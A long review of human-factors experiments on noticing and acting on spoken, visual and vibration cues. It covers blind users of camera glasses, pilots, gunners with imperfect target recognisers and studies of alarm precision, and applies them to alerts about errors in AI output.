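*Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (Lee, Sato and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of people trying to check a system while doing something else. Ten blind people wore smart glasses that took a photograph every second and used real computer vision to describe anyone approaching. A wearer might hear, "a person is near on the left, not looking at you." Each participant walked down a corridor eight times and asked the person they met for directions to an office, so they had to listen to the glasses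 while walking and holding a conversation. The study had no comparison condition without those other tasks, and it did not count the errors participants caught.

The glasses missed the person in two-thirds of the photographs that showed one, mostly because the person was too far away. When they detected someone, roughly 60% of the distance estimates were right. Yet one participant could not recall the system being wrong. Another thought it had "goofed" once but couldn't be sure, since there might have been more people in the corridor.

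Six of the ten said that they waited for several estimates before relying on one. This works well against random errors. If each photograph independently had a 67% chance of missing someone, the chance of five misses in a row would be:

0.67⁵ ≈ 14%

But the photographs were not independent. A person too far away to detect in one photograph was probably still too far away a second later. The glasses also estimated distance from the size of a face in the image, which could vary with the wearer's height and the angle of the camera. A wearer whose height skewed the estimates could hear the same wrong distance five times and become more confident in it.

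Voices gave participants a better way to check the glasses' output. When the glasses named members of the research team, seven participants were confident about the names because they could compare them with the speaker's voice, which did not depend on the camera. Similarly, one participant noticed that the glasses were out of date when they reported someone in front of him who he knew had walked away. Nobody had an equivalent way to check whether a silent stranger was looking at them, and seven participants said they had no sure way to verify some of the estimates.

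The speech also interfered with other listening. Four participants worried that noise would drown out the glasses or that the glasses would drown out their surroundings. One found constant updates "a little overwhelming" and wanted them to stop during conversations, even though the glasses already left out estimates that hadn't changed since the last photograph.

Lee and colleagues suggest using touch to reduce the load on the listener's hearing, but they did not test it. They mention an earlier belt that used touch to show where a nearby person was, though its designers had not evaluated it with blind people. A belt like that could let someone follow a conversation while learning that another person was approaching, but it would not show whether the camera was right.

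None of the error rates in this section come from the 2025 and 2026 models that describe photographs in fluent paragraphs. Such descriptions give a blind listener more details to compare with what she knows, but also more that she can't check.

### When a listener needs something to read or feel

A listener can check spoken output against something she already knows or can hear, such as a message she has just dictated or a friend's voice. She can also ask for a name letter by letter or a number digit by digit, which reveals errors she would miss in ordinary speech. Checking every word this way would be far too slow, so she would need to know which words to doubt.

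Comparing an AI summary with a long contract by ear is much harder. The manager would have to remember the summary's notice period while she listened for the matching clause, and any interruption could make her forget the period or miss the clause. On a screen, she could compare the two figures side by side, during the meeting or after it.

A refreshable braille display offers some of the same advantages to people who can't see a screen. It raises and lowers small pins to form text under the fingers, so a reader can go back over a line, tell "sight" from "site" and find a misplaced apostrophe. But only about one in ten people with a visual impairment reads braille, and using the display requires a free hand.

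Simpler touch cues can carry less information. Jiang, Kuang and Fan (2024), in *How Can Haptic Feedback Assist People with Blind and Low Vision (BLV)*, reviewed 132 papers on touch-based tools and reported that vibration suits notifications and directions, while pressure is better for conveying graphics. Fingers can feel finer detail than hands or wrists. Most of the tools used the fingers, and fewer than five papers covered wrists, waists and other less common body parts, so there is little evidence about how well blind people can use cues there.

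A vibration could still be useful alongside speech. While the manager listened to a dictated message, a buzz at the wrist could mark words the recogniser had transcribed with low confidence, without covering them with another sound. She could save the place to read later or ask the voice to spell the words out immediately.

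## Wrist vibrations that announce changes in cockpit automation

A wrist vibration helps a busy person only if they notice it and remember what it means. In the late 1990s, the engineer Nadine Sarter and her colleagues began testing whether pilots, who often missed changes in what their automated cockpits were doing, could do both. Participants in the experiments below monitored simulated automation or simple computer signals, not AI output, and nearly always had a demanding second task.

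### An autopilot that changes mode by itself

An airliner's autopilot works in modes, such as holding a fixed altitude or descending at a set speed. A modern system typically has more than 20. Pilots select modes, but the computer also switches between them without a command from them. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* attributes these automatic switches to links between systems, sensor readings and rules that the designers built in.

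When cockpit automation changes mode, the main sign is a change of a few letters on the flight mode annunciator, a row of short labels on the pilot's main display. Suppose a pilot descending towards an airport turns to her radio and doesn't see one abbreviation replace another as the autopilot levels the aircraft off. She may discover the change only when the aircraft is too high to land, which researchers call an automation surprise.

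The autopilot in this example may have worked as its designers intended, but the pilot no longer knows what the aircraft is doing. A cue for the switch therefore signals a change that may or may not be a mistake.

### Two studies with instructor pilots

Sarter studied visual cues with Mark Nikolic and vibrations with Aaron Sklar, publishing the vibration study in 1999. In both studies, instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. They had to detect mode changes they had not commanded and other events, such as nearby traffic, that sometimes occurred at the same moment. Their flying duties ranged from none, with the autopilot on, to managing the automation, which was the hardest.

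Nikolic and Sarter compared the standard labels with two cues meant for the edge of vision. One was a more conspicuous version of the labels, and the other was a strip along the bottom of both monitors. The cue's colour showed which of two kinds of mode change had happened.

Sklar and Sarter strapped small vibrating devices, called tactors, to the pilots' wrists. A vibration on the inner wrist meant one kind of change, and one on the outer wrist meant the other. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the 21 pilots averaged more than 600 hours of flying. A third had only the standard labels, a third had only vibrations, and a third had both, which made the vibration a redundant cue.

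Pilots who had only the labels noticed 83% of the mode changes. Both groups with vibrations noticed nearly all of them, so adding labels to the vibrations could hardly improve detection further. The vibrations did not make pilots worse at keeping to the flight path or noticing traffic.

Vibrations helped most when pilots were busiest. Sarter reports that pilots with vibrations detected nearly all changes, even while managing the automation. According to Ohio State University, they detected up to 40% more changes than pilots with labels. Since detection can't exceed 100%, pilots with labels must have caught at most about 71% of changes in their worst condition (100 ÷ 1.4).

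Pilots also reacted faster to vibrations. For one event they took about two seconds instead of five, and for most others they were about a second faster.

The two visual cues did better than the standard labels, but pilots still missed a considerable number of changes with them, especially under heavy load. Touch therefore looks like the better channel, but this comparison is less reliable than those within each study because it uses results from different experiments.

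Pilots rarely misread the cues. They misinterpreted 7 of the 168 mode changes in the vibration condition, or about 4%, and only 1 of the 576 in the visual conditions. A pilot guessing between two meanings would have been wrong half the time. Colour may have been easier to read than a position on the wrist, although the visual error rate is slightly understated because the total includes changes that pilots didn't see and so couldn't misread.

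Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while they were using the arm that wore the tactor, for instance to move the controls. The shaking of a real aircraft could also hide the vibration. Office workers don't have to deal with that shaking, but typing keeps both arms busy, and we can't tell from these studies how many vibrations a typist would miss.

### How a flash gets lost

People can't read at the edge of their vision, but they are very good at detecting movement and changes in brightness there. If everything else on a display is still, a light that suddenly comes on draws the eye almost automatically.

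Cockpit displays are rarely still, so a new light is one change among many, and a green light among green symbols does not stand out by its colour either. In a follow-up study, Orr, Nikolic and Sarter found that people detected significantly fewer lights when the lights appeared among moving objects of a similar colour. Sarter thinks this partly explains why pilots missed so many of the visual cues.

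Stress and a heavy workload can also narrow the area in which people notice things, an effect psychologists call tunnel vision. Pilots seem less prone to it than other people because they have practised dividing their attention across several displays. A warning light at the edge of the screen might therefore work less well for people without that training.

The same problem could affect a dashboard for AI agents. If three agents are writing text and code on a developer's screens, the movement would make her more likely to miss a small light there than on a still screen. A vibration avoids this problem, though whatever her hands and arms are doing could mask it.

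### Cues that describe the interruption

A person who feels a plain buzz knows only that something has happened, so she has to stop what she is doing to find out whether it matters. An informative cue also indicates something about what happened, so she can decide whether to stop.

In *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management*, Ho, Nikolic and Sarter tested whether people use information about a task that is waiting for them. Thirty-two students directed simulated air traffic while a flashing red box announced smaller tasks. Half the students immediately saw how urgent each new task was, how long they had to start it and whether it would involve sight, sound or touch, while the other half had to click to see this information.

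Students who had to click to see the information did worse on urgent tasks, which began as soon as they responded to the red box, than on tasks that could wait. Students who saw the information automatically did equally well on both. Those who had to click made 61% of their requests within two seconds of noticing the box, which suggests they wanted the information.

Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, tested cues that carried information themselves. Thirty engineering students spent most of the experiment checking sums. A two-digit number appeared on the screen, then a plus or minus sign, then a second number, then an answer that might be wrong. Each sum took six seconds to appear, and students then had four seconds to respond. The main task was therefore a simple form of error checking, and any cue that disrupted it would make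 students miss some errors.

During half the sums, a cue announced that one of three water systems needed attention. People who switched to the water task had to open a valve until a tank filled. The vibrations came through a glove, on the backs of three fingers, and the visual cues were three circles above the sum that could flash green. Both used the same code:

- **Location.** The finger or circle showed which system needed attention.
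- **Pulse rate.** One, five or fifteen pulses per second meant low, medium or high importance.
- **Length.** A cue of about three seconds meant a short task, and one of about six seconds meant a long task.

In a third condition, an exclamation mark appeared over a small clock icon for six seconds, with no further information. Every participant used all three types of cue, and after each sum they reported whether they had noticed a cue and what it meant.

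| | Exclamation mark | Flashing circles | Finger vibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues noticed | 83.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Location read correctly | – | 96.5% | 93.7% |
| Importance read correctly | – | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| Length read correctly | – | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Sums judged correctly, no cue | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Sums judged correctly, with cue | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.8% |

The last two rows leave out sums that people abandoned to do the water task. Only the flashing circles made people significantly worse at judging the sums. With vibrations, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Hameed and colleagues suggest that a flash near the sum pulled people's eyes away from it, which a vibration would not do.

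Reading the whole message was much harder than noticing it. People got all three parts right in only 70.7% of presentations. That is about what one would expect if mistakes on each part happened independently. Averaged over the two kinds of cue, people read location correctly 95.1% of the time, importance 88.2% and length 83.1%:

0.951 × 0.882 × 0.831 ≈ 70%

Each extra part of a message gives people another chance to misread it. By the same calculation, if the cues had shown only location and importance, people would probably have read both correctly about 84% of the time.

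When participants read the importance correctly, they switched to 93% of the high-importance tasks, 47% of the medium ones and 1% of the low ones, much as instructed. The length of the task made almost no difference to whether they switched, so they would have lost little without that information. Length was also the hardest part of the cue to read, perhaps because people had to keep track of the cue for more than three seconds while doing arithmetic, whereas a location is clear from the first pulse.

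### Is it touch, or just a stronger signal?

The vibrations raised detection from 83% to 99%, but the flashing circles did exactly as well. The circles were more salient than the exclamation mark because they were larger, brighter and separate from the rest of the display, and the vibrations were probably more salient too. The experiment shows that people notice strong cues more often than weak ones, but it gives no evidence that they notice vibrations more often than equally salient visual cues.

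The conditions also differed in what people had to do when a cue appeared, which might have mattered. People never had to switch tasks or work out what the exclamation mark meant, so they lost nothing by overlooking it.

The setting also made the informative cues easy to notice. People looked steadily at the middle of the screen, rested their hands on a table that did not shake, and got a cue on half of all trials. Hameed and colleagues expect smaller gains in some real workplaces, although they doubt that these conditions explain the whole benefit.

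In most comparisons between channels, one cue is stronger than the other as well as coming through a different sense. This salience confound is hard to avoid because brightness and vibration have no common unit. One solution is to adjust the cues until people notice them equally often when they have nothing else to do, and then add the second task.

Suppose people working without a second task notice an icon 95% of the time and a vibration equally often. If both rates drop to 85% when the second task begins, the choice of channel makes no difference. If the rate for the icon drops to 80% and the rate for the vibration stays at 95%, the second task interferes less with noticing the vibration. The starting rates should be below 100%, because people can notice a cue every time whether it is barely strong enough or far stronger than necessary.

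The pilot study partly supports this, since the advantage of vibrations grew as pilots got busier. But a heavy workload may impair detection of a faint cue more than a strong one, even when both come through the same sense. That could explain why the vibrations' advantage over the tiny labels grew.

Ho and colleagues made a fairer comparison, though of whole tasks rather than alerts. They interrupted people who were directing traffic with a second task, counting fast pulses mixed in with slow ones. The pulses were flashing circles, beeps or vibrations on the wrists. People did about equally well with all three when they stopped directing traffic to count, but when they did both at once, they made significantly more mistakes with the flashes than with the beeps or vibrations.

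People seemed to know this, as they carried on directing traffic during about 37% of the sound and touch tasks but only 16% of the visual ones, and put off visual tasks for longer when they could. The result fits multiple-resource theory, although people might just have lost time looking back and forth to the circles at the bottom of the screen. They also chose when to do both tasks at once, so the occasions may not have been equally difficult.

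Adding vibration to a visual warning does not always help. *The Role of Tactile Cueing in Multimodal Displays*, a NASA review (Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper, 2021), describes another air-traffic experiment, published by Ngo, Pierce and Spence in 2012. The display already highlighted conflicting aircraft in red, and the researchers added a tone, a vibration at the waist, or both. People did better when the warning included the tone, but the vibration alone added nothing to the red highlighting.

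### Looking sooner without judging better

In *Interruption Management* (2005), Hopp, Smith and colleagues tested touch cues in a setting where people had to do some work after noticing them. Sixty-one students watched aircraft cross a map and had to warn or fire on the hostile ones, which took about 31 mouse clicks a minute. Every 20 to 70 seconds, two gauges and a question about them appeared for 10 to 20 seconds on a screen to the left or right, too far back to see without turning. A typical question was whether the readings were more than 10 units apart.

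For 29 of the students, a buzzer in the shoulder of a vest vibrated on the side where the question had appeared, while the other 32 had to remember to look for it.

| | Shoulder vibrations | No cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge questions attempted | 94% | 86% |
| Average time to a correct answer | 5.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Attempted questions answered wrongly | 17% | 19% |
| Aircraft needing action that got it | 89.4% | 90.0% |
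| Aircraft wrongly acted on | 13.7% | 14.2% |

The vibrations got people to look at more questions, and sooner, but the difference in wrong answers was too small to count as an improvement. On these averages, someone with vibrations would have answered about 35 of the 45 questions correctly, and someone without them about 31. About three-quarters of that gain came from attempting more questions. The rest came from the slightly lower error rate, which could easily be due to chance.

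This pattern is expected from a cue that indicates where to look but gives no information about the answer. The cue also had little downside for the students. Both groups had the same sensitivity on the aircraft task (d′ = 2.35) and nearly the same criterion, and they found the work about equally demanding.

Hopp and colleagues suspect that the vibrations helped by giving people less to remember. Students who had them could concentrate on the aircraft until they felt a buzz, while the others had to remember to check the side screens every so often. The manager on her conference call has the same problem as this second group if she plans to check the summary later and nothing reminds her.

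Of the students who received vibrations, 71% said they usually finished what they were doing before they turned to the question. That may explain why the aircraft task didn't suffer, as well as some of the questions they missed. The comparison group had no cue, so a beep or a light might have worked just as well.

### How much a vibration can mean

Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper report that the frequency of a vibration has to change by around 30% before people feel a difference, compared with about 0.3% for a sound. A vibration of 200 cycles per second would have to speed up to about 260, while a listener could hear a tone rise from 200 to 201. A stronger vibration also feels faster, so varying strength and frequency together may confuse people.

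Those figures come from comparing one vibration with another, but someone who feels a single buzz during a meeting must recognise it from memory. One researcher estimated that people could tell apart only three to five rates on a finger. Hameed and colleagues suggest giving a reference pulse first, which should make importance and length easier to read but would lengthen the cue.

Location works better. In one study described in the NASA review, people followed a route using the position of vibrations from a belt of eight tactors, and all of them reached every waypoint. Rhythm is also easy to recognise.

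People can learn vibrations with arbitrary meanings too. In one experiment, participants spent about 25 minutes learning to link nine vibrations to concepts such as the names of fruit. They then identified 81% of the vibrations that differed in frequency and 73% of those that differed in wave shape. These are good results for nine meanings, but the participants were concentrating on the vibrations.

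Vibration signals are harder to use when people are busy. Another group of researchers designed seven vibrations that people learned easily but took significantly longer to detect under a heavier workload. A more extreme study tested two people who had learned to recognise four directions from vibrations on their backs. They were almost always right on the ground, but right only 44% of the time during short periods of weightlessness on a NASA aircraft. Later measurements suggested that the vibrations felt just as strong in weightlessness, and the researchers suspected that the participants were using much of their attention to keep track of their bodies. This evidence is only tentative because the study had two participants.

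A second vibration elsewhere on the body can also mask the first, and people may fail to notice that a pattern has changed. A developer who gets messages, calendar reminders and agent alerts through the same watch may have trouble telling them apart.

A cautious designer would therefore start with vibrations for two or three meanings, preferably at different places on the body. A buzz on the left wrist might mean that an agent is waiting for an answer, and one on the right that it has changed a file outside its folder. Rapid pulses could mark urgent cases. The screen would have to show the file's name.

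### A change is not an error

The cockpit computer makes the mode changes itself, so a designer can set it to vibrate the wrist tactor at every change. To detect a change, the pilots mostly had to feel the vibration, and they did this almost perfectly.

A pilot who notices a mode change still has to decide whether it was wrong. When the autopilot levels off, she has to read the new mode and compare it with her clearance from air traffic control, the terrain and her own plan, and the vibration gives her none of that information. Sklar and Sarter measured whether pilots noticed the changes and could tell which of two kinds they were, so the near-perfect scores don't show whether the pilots would have recognised an inappropriate change. In the shoulder-buzzer experiment, people did have to make a judgement after the cue, and they judged no better than people who got no cue.

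Some events in an AI agent's work are like mode changes. The agent's software can record that it has opened a new website, deleted a file or stopped to wait, and a vibration could reliably announce each of these. Software might also be able to record that the agent estimated a child's ticket price at the aquarium, provided the agent marked the figure as an estimate. The user would then know there was a guess to check, but she would still have to find the real price.

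A vibration for every guess an agent records could take up a lot of the user's time. Suppose the agent records 50 guesses in a day and five are wrong. The user might notice nearly all 50 vibrations, but she would have to check all 50 guesses to find the five errors, which would take 50 minutes at a minute each. A program that buzzed only for guesses it classified as wrong would save most of that time, but it would also buzz for some correct guesses and miss some wrong ones.

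## Touch cues from a target recogniser that makes mistakes

Software that alerts people to suspected errors sometimes flags good output and misses bad output. US Army researchers studied the effects of both mistakes in a simulated combat vehicle, where gunners had several tasks to do at once and vibrations around the waist pointed them towards targets. The target recogniser behind the vibrations was simulated, and the experimenters planned its errors.

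### A gunner with three jobs

The Army was planning a vehicle with a crew of three, none of whom would be free to control its ground robot. A workload analysis had suggested giving that job to the gunner. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, had 24 students try the combined role. During three 15-minute drives, the students had these tasks:

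- **Gunnery.** They turned their view with a joystick, fired on 10 hostile targets and reported 10 civilians aloud.
- **Robot.** They looked for more targets through a robot's camera. On one drive they only watched the video, on another the robot drove itself while they also examined still images, and on another they steered it.
- **Communication.** Every 33 seconds a synthetic voice tested their reasoning or memory, for example by asking which direction the enemy was from the robot.

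When the recogniser signalled a hostile target, one of eight tactors around the student's abdomen vibrated to show the target's direction. A red dot beside a small diagram of the vehicle gave the same information, so the vibration was redundant. Because the recogniser ignored civilians, Chen and Terrence used the number of civilians a student reported as a rough measure of how much attention the student gave the gunnery screen.

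### When the recogniser was always right

In an earlier experiment with similar tasks, Chen and Terrence used a recogniser that made no mistakes. It significantly improved gunnery, and people found over 80% of the hostile targets. It also improved the robot and communication tasks, according to *Effects Of Tactile Cueing On Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks*, a journal article on the experiment. When vibrations and dots were both available, 65% of people relied mainly on the vibrations and 15% mainly on the dots.

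However, people reported significantly fewer civilians when they had the recogniser's help. Chen and Terrence think the cues let people switch tasks more efficiently and so spend less time looking around the gunnery screen. People searching for Ts had a similar problem with pictures that had no box.

### When it raised false alarms or missed targets

In the 2008 experiment, half the students had a recogniser prone to false alarms. On each drive it signalled all 10 hostile targets but also gave 8 false alerts. The other half had a recogniser prone to misses, which gave no false alerts but signalled only 2 of the 10 targets. Both recognisers were right in 12 of 20 cases (60%).

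| Robot task | Recogniser's errors | Hostile targets found | Civilians reported | Robot's targets found | Spoken questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | False alarms | 78% | 33% | 91% | 80% |
| Watching video | Misses | 61% | 58% | 91% | 87% |
| Robot drives itself | False alarms | 55% | 44% | 64% | 77% |
| Robot drives itself | Misses | 53% | 47% | 74% | 81% |
| Steering the robot | False alarms | 64% | 32% | 77% | 78% |
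| Steering the robot | Misses | 50% | 41% | 64% | 81% |

People found significantly more hostile targets when they only had to watch the robot's video. The better recogniser for the robot task depended on how demanding the task was. People who steered the robot did better with the recogniser that gave false alarms, while people whose robot drove itself did better with the one that missed targets.

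The recogniser that was prone to false alarms signalled every hostile target, but people still missed about a third of them. Some people may have stopped following the cues, and others may have turned the right way without seeing the target.

When the recogniser was prone to misses, people found an average of 5.5 of the 10 hostile targets. The recogniser signalled only 2 of the 10, so people found at least 3.5 of the 8 it missed, or at least 43%. The experiment had no group without a recogniser, so we can't tell whether people would have found more of these targets unaided.

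Chen and Terrence did not ask people to report the recogniser's errors. A student who followed a vibration to an empty field probably realised it was a false alarm, but the results would not show that. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how people performed with a faulty recogniser than of whether they knew when it was wrong.

### Who coped with which errors

Before the drives, the students filled in a questionnaire about how well they control their attention, with items such as whether they find it easy to write while talking on the phone. Chen and Terrence compared the half with higher scores to the half with lower scores. These are the shares of hostile targets they found, averaged over the three drives:

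| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower attentional control | 73% (5 people) | 50% (7 people) |
| Higher attentional control | 60% (7 people) | 62% (5 people) |

Chen and Terrence think people with lower scores depended on the recogniser because they found multitasking hard. Depending on it worked well when it signalled every target and badly when it missed most of them. People with higher scores seemed to trust their own searching more, although the two groups gave the recogniser similar trust ratings.

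Chen and Terrence also concluded that false alarms hurt people with higher scores more than misses did. The simple averages hardly show this, since these people found 60% of the targets with false alarms and 62% with misses. The statistical test also divided people by spatial ability, which left two of its eight subgroups with one person each. If we weight every subgroup equally, as such a test normally does, the averages become 53% and 70%. Much of that gap comes from one person who found more than 80% of the targets.

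Detection also varied with spatial ability, measured with tests such as comparing rotated cubes. The half with higher scores found about 65% of the hostile targets, and the other half found about 55%. People with higher scores tended to prefer the vibrations, and those with lower scores the dots. Overall, preferences were more evenly divided than with the perfect recogniser, with 41% relying mainly on vibrations and 36% on dots.

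### Compliance and reliance

The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alert system. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is assuming that all is well when the system is silent. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to alerts slowly or ignore them. Misses reduce reliance, so people keep checking for themselves and have less attention for other work.

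Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this theory in the tracking experiment mentioned earlier, which they published in a journal in 2007. While tracking a target, the 32 students had to work out whether a gauge reading had left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Some of them had an aid, a simple simulated automation that alerted them to failures by voice.

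The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One version of the aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, so only 56% of its alerts were right. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| Aid | Sensitivity (d′) | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.4 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.9 seconds |
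| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.9 seconds |

The aid's misses affected people much as the theory predicts. People still responded to a true alert in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as people with the perfect aid, so the misses didn't reduce their compliance. They kept watching the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed, but their tracking got worse.

That 95% is far higher than the catch rates in the flight simulator, and much of the difference comes from the test conditions. The researchers told people which kind of error to expect, most failures were silent, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the answer was right. Someone reviewing mostly correct AI output rarely has any of these advantages.

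False alarms reduced compliance, as expected, but people still accepted 35% of them. People took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, and they were worse at detecting failures than people with no aid.

False alarms also reduced reliance, which the simple theory does not predict. This aid never missed a failure, so people could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But even when it was silent, they tracked worse than people with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues report similar evidence from eye movements in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an experiment with simulated drones by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, where frequent false alarms drew people's gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

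One explanation is that false alarms are more obvious than misses, so they lead people to conclude the whole system is bad. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to make both errors equally obvious. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with no second task. In two of the four rounds, a red or green cue came before each grid. In all four, the students learned after each answer whether it was right.

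Reliance on the green cues still disappeared when only 75% of the red cues were right, although 90% of the green ones were. Compliance with the red cues did not depend on how often the green ones were right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relying on its green cues.

Less reliance on an aid isn't always an improvement. In all four versions of that experiment, people would have done better by simply following the cues. They relied on the cues too little, like the people who gave too little weight to GPT-4o's confident answers.

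### A setting with more false alarms and better tracking

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe found a case in which more false alarms seemed worthwhile. Student pilots did a tracking task like flying while a simulated system warned them, by sight or sound, about aircraft that would come too close. When the researchers set the system to warn more readily, which produced more false alarms, the pilots complied with the warnings less but tracked better.

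The difference from Dixon's result may come from the number of false alarms. With simple on-off warnings, the system that warned more readily missed 4 conflicts instead of 10, while the share of its warnings that were correct fell only from 78% to 72%, still well above the 56% in Dixon's experiment.

This may not settle the disagreement, though. In four dissertation experiments with a similar traffic display, Colcombe found that aids with higher false-alarm rates led to worse tracking and less accurate memory.

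### Why most alerts can be wrong

The share of alerts that are right is called their precision. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that precision matters to the people receiving alerts because they can learn it from experience. A detector's hit and false-alarm rates are harder for them to see. The formula is:

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

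Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on the detector. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. It gives 18 true alerts and 49 false ones:

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

This detector is right about 949 of the 1,000 outputs, or about 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 98%. Only 2 of the 933 unflagged outputs are wrong, but nearly three-quarters of the alerts are false.

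When the AI makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alerts are false. If 5 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same detector would give about 4.5 true alerts and 50 false ones, so only 8% of its alerts would be right.

A precision of 27% is low enough to cause false-alarm fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly to alerts or ignore them after many false alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were right, but slowly when 25% were.

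People also tend to respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are right, which psychologists call probability matching. A reviewer who did this with the invented detector would check about 18 of its 67 alerts. Unless she could tell which alerts were more likely to be right, she would find only about 5 of the 18 errors.

She would do better to check either all the alerts or none of them. If each check takes a minute, she spends 67 minutes to find 18 errors, or about 3.7 minutes per error. Checking every alert is worthwhile if fixing a missed error later would take longer than that. Otherwise, she should ignore them all.

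Letting people verify alerts seems to help a lot. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people, who did a simulated quality-control job alongside other tasks. The share of alerts that were right ranged from 10% to 90%. When at most half were right and people couldn't check them, most people left many alerts unanswered. This happened far less when they could look at the underlying data. The benefit depended on how busy people were with other tasks, but not on how much effort a check took.

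For AI output, this is a reason to put the evidence next to the alert. A manager who could open the relevant contract clause with one click would have less reason to dismiss a warning about the notice period.

### When each alert is a vibration

Suppose the invented detector signals each alert with a vibration that its user cannot help noticing. If she receives the 1,000 outputs over an eight-hour day, she feels a buzz about every seven minutes, and 49 of the 67 buzzes are false alarms.

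She can finish a paragraph before looking at a mark on the screen, and she can ignore the marks if she stops trusting them. A vibration interrupts her at once, whether or not it is right. If she stops checking the output when she feels a vibration, she is still interrupted 67 times a day but no longer catches the errors.

She needs more precise alerts. Stronger vibrations would not help, because she already notices all of them. The detector's developer could set it to flag an output only when the evidence is stronger. By the bell-curve model used earlier for reviewers, a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of correct outputs would still catch about 73% of the errors. It would give about 24 alerts instead of 67, and 60% of them would be right, but the number of silent errors would rise from 2 to between 5 and 6.

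### Graded alerts

A likelihood alert avoids some of that price by showing how probable an error is. The invented detector could use a vibration for outputs that pass the stricter cutoff and a quiet mark on the screen for those that pass only the looser one. On average, the alerts would divide like this:

| Cue | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 14.5 | 9.8 | 60% |
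| Screen mark | 3.5 | 39.2 | 8% |
| Both together | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The detector would flag the same outputs as before, but the user would be interrupted about 24 times, mostly with good reason, and could review the 43 screen marks when she had time.

Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that recent research shows three-level alarms can reduce some of the problems with on-off alarms. Wickens and Colcombe describe two earlier studies that favour graded alerts. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues found that graded alerts helped people with the alerted task when a tracking task was difficult, but did not affect their tracking. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that graded visual alerts made people more accurate at a search task, but participants had no second task.

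Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from graded alerts in their own experiments. Their spoken alerts were "conflict" for a likely collision threat and "traffic" for a doubtful one, and the visual versions were red and amber borders. In the first experiment, with 12 student pilots, graded alerts sped up responses when tracking was easy and slowed them when it was hard. Colcombe's dissertation also reported that graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by extra false alarms.

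However, these alerts may have been of little use. In the first experiment, 81% of the high-level alerts were right, compared with 78% of the ordinary on-off alerts. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. Grading barely helped pilots tell which warnings to trust, because more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts and most warnings were right anyway. In the invented example, where errors are rare, grading raises the precision of the interrupting alerts from 27% to 60%. A fair test for AI output would need errors to be about as rare as they are in practice.

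Wickens and Colcombe used only sight and sound. A designer could vary the vibration with the likelihood of an error, for example by using faster pulses for likelier errors, but students in the water-tank experiment misread the importance of about one vibration in ten. Using vibrations only for likely errors and screen marks for doubtful ones avoids that problem, because the user only has to notice which channel the alert came through.

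## Sound and vibration cues under heavy load

Busy people can miss a sound or vibration that they would otherwise notice easily. The experiments in this section measured how often this happens, using simple signals such as tones, alarms, taps and buzzes rather than AI output. Most gave participants a second task. Participants usually only had to report the signal, so the results show how often people notice a cue, not whether they go on to check the output.

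### Sound, vibration or both

Gaillet and colleagues recruited 25 people and analysed the results of 21. Each person wore headphones and a vibrating belt, and pulled a joystick trigger as fast as possible on noticing a target. The target was one of these:

- a burst of noise that seemed to come from behind, on the left or the right
- a vibration on the left or right of the back
- both at once, on the same side or on opposite sides.

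Every target lasted a fifth of a second, and a response that took more than two seconds counted as a miss. Each five-minute block contained 60 targets of a single kind, so people knew which kind to expect. In one session they only had to detect targets. In the other they also did the four piloting tasks of the flight-simulator battery, after 15 minutes of practice. The researchers told them to prioritize the targets and the tracking task if they could not keep up.

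| Target | Average response, targets only | Average response, with piloting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 323 ms | 626 ms |
| Sound | 260 ms | 599 ms |
| Both, same side | 256 ms | 548 ms |
| Both, opposite sides | 256 ms | 550 ms |

People missed 0.10% of the targets when they had nothing else to do and 11.35% when they also had the piloting tasks. While multitasking, they missed the vibration significantly more often than any other target. Combined cues did not significantly reduce misses compared with sound alone. The researchers excluded one person who missed more than half the targets in two of the multitasking blocks, and including that person might have raised the miss rate a little.

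Busy people responded about 50 milliseconds faster to combined sound and vibration cues than to sound alone, and the combined cues did not harm their performance on the piloting tasks. It made no difference whether the sound and vibration came from the same side.

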